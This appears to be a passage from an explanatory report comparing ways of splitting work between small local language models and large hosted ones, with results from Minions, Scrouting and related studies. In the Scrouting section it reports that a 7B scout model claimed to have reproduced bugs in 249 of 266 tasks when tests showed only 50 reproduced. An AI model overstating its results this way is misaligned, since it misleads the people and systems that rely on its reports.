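- The Qwen runs in the 15-task study came later and had no direct runs of their own for comparison.
- In the five-task study, the worker didn't receive a list of constraints that Opus had written for it. Two of its prompts were also cut short, both in runs that failed.
- An AI assistant helped to write the tasks and hidden tests. For the five-task study, no copy of the tests from before the runs survives.
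- The costs leave out electricity, hardware and Jain's own time, and the records are private, so nobody else can check them.

All the tasks were small, and writing the request cost nearly as much as doing the work. Delegation might be worthwhile for long, repetitive code that takes two sentences to describe. Jain tried one such task, writing twelve similar adapters for a program, but the worker ran out of time before returning any code.

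### When the small model reads and the large one decides

Providers also charge for every token a hosted model reads. In the reverse arrangement, a small local model reads the long material and reduces it to a short extract, which a hosted model then reasons about.

Narayan, Biderman and colleagues (2025), in *Minions*, tested this on questions about financial reports, medical records and scientific papers. When the local and hosted models simply chatted about the document, the hosted model's instructions were too complicated. Llama 3.2 3B did 56 points better when each instruction in a list came as a separate request, and 13% worse on a simple extraction when the text grew from under 1,000 tokens to over 65,000. The researchers therefore designed a stricter procedure:

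1. The hosted model, GPT-4o, sees the question but not the document. It writes a short program that cuts the document into pieces and pairs each piece with a simple instruction, such as finding the total revenue for 2015.
2. The local model carries out each instruction on its piece. It returns an answer with a supporting quotation, or declines if the piece doesn't contain one.
3. The program discards the empty results and sends the rest to GPT-4o, which either answers the question or asks for another round.

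| Set-up | Right answers | GPT-4o cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o reads everything | 72.4% | $0.233 |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 44.4% | none |
| Free chat between GPT-4o and the 8B model | 63.0% | $0.008 |
| The three-step procedure, 8B model | 70.9% | $0.042 |
| The three-step procedure, 3B model | 66.2% | $0.052 |

The free chat was about 30 times cheaper than GPT-4o alone and kept 87% of its accuracy. The three-step procedure was 5.7 times cheaper and kept 97.9%, but only about half with a 1B model. For questions whose answer is in one place, an ordinary search program did as well. On the financial reports, sending GPT-4o 50 or more passages found by keyword search gave better answers than sending the whole report. Search worked less well for summarising novels, where the relevant material is spread throughout. The extracts still go to an outside company, so the method doesn't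 solve the privacy problem on its own.

In coding, NS, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Scrouting*, trained a 7B model to explore a project and write a one-page note for a larger model. The note lists the files that probably need changing, what the scout has already ruled out, and a test that reproduces the bug. On 266 Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro:

| System | Tasks solved | Cost per solved task |
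|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 158 | $1.274 |
| Kimi K2.5, a cheaper model, alone | 149 | $0.190 |
| Kimi K2.5 with the scout's note | 159 | $0.227 |
| Scout's note, with a router choosing among four models | 159 | $0.230 |

The system matched Opus at about a fifth of the cost. Most of the saving comes from using Kimi, which on its own was already close to Opus. With the note, Kimi solved ten more tasks at about 80 cents for each extra one, but the evidence for that gain is thin. When four models tried 99 other bugs with and without the note, the average gain was 1.8 points, too small to tell from chance.

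The router was meant to estimate the difficulty of each task and send the hard ones to a stronger model. It sent 263 of the 266 tasks to Kimi and solved no more than Kimi alone. NS and colleagues suggest why it is hard to improve accuracy this way. On three coding benchmarks, a stronger model solved 77% to 94% of the tasks that a weaker one solved, so there were few tasks that only the weaker model solved. A router can still save money, but only if it can predict when the cheap model will succeed.

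The scout's output also needed checking. It reported reproducing the bug in 249 of the 266 tasks, but when a program ran the tests, only 50 reproduced the bug and 174 provably did not. The program removed the false claims before the larger model read the note.

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak et al., 2025) argues for using small models much more widely, because most of an agent's calls to a model are narrow and repetitive, such as choosing a tool or filling in a template. A 7B model costs 10 to 30 times less to serve than one of 70B to 175B, and it can learn a fixed output format overnight, using the agent's own logs as training examples. The paper estimates that small models could handle about 60% of the calls in MetaGPT, 40% in Open Operator and 70% in Cradle, three open-source agents. These estimates come from reading how each agent uses its model and were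 not tested by replacing the calls.

Belcak and colleagues address two objections to using small models. The first is that a larger model of the same generation will always understand language better. They reply that training the small model on the narrow task can close the gap, which fits the earlier results for LoRA on a few hundred labels. The second is that a provider can keep its large model busy around the clock, while a company's small model sits idle much of the time. They accept that this may be enough reason to use the large model in some cases. The smallest models may also fail to format tool requests correctly, as the 2B model did in the data-engineering test.

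*Intelligence per Watt* (2025) gives the broadest estimate of what local models can take over. It ran a million queries on more than 20 models and found that local ones could handle 88.7% of single questions in chat and reasoning. Dividing the queries between local and hosted models cut energy, computing and cost by 60% to 80%. Single questions are easier than agent work, though.

The local model can try every job first, with a program checking its output and sending only the failures to the hosted model. This removes the need to guess beforehand how difficult a job is. In the data-engineering test, Qwen3.5 4B passed 77% of its workspace attempts. If a program could recognise failures as well as that test's checker did, only 23% of such jobs would need the larger model. The same approach works for classification when a model's probabilities show which items it is unsure about.

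These savings matter mostly at volume. An Opus session in Jain's 15-task study cost about 15 cents, as much as 18 seconds of a person's time at $30 an hour. For one function, if a local model's output takes an extra minute to check, using it costs more than using the hosted model. For 100,000 similar jobs that a program can check, the hosted model would cost about $15,000.
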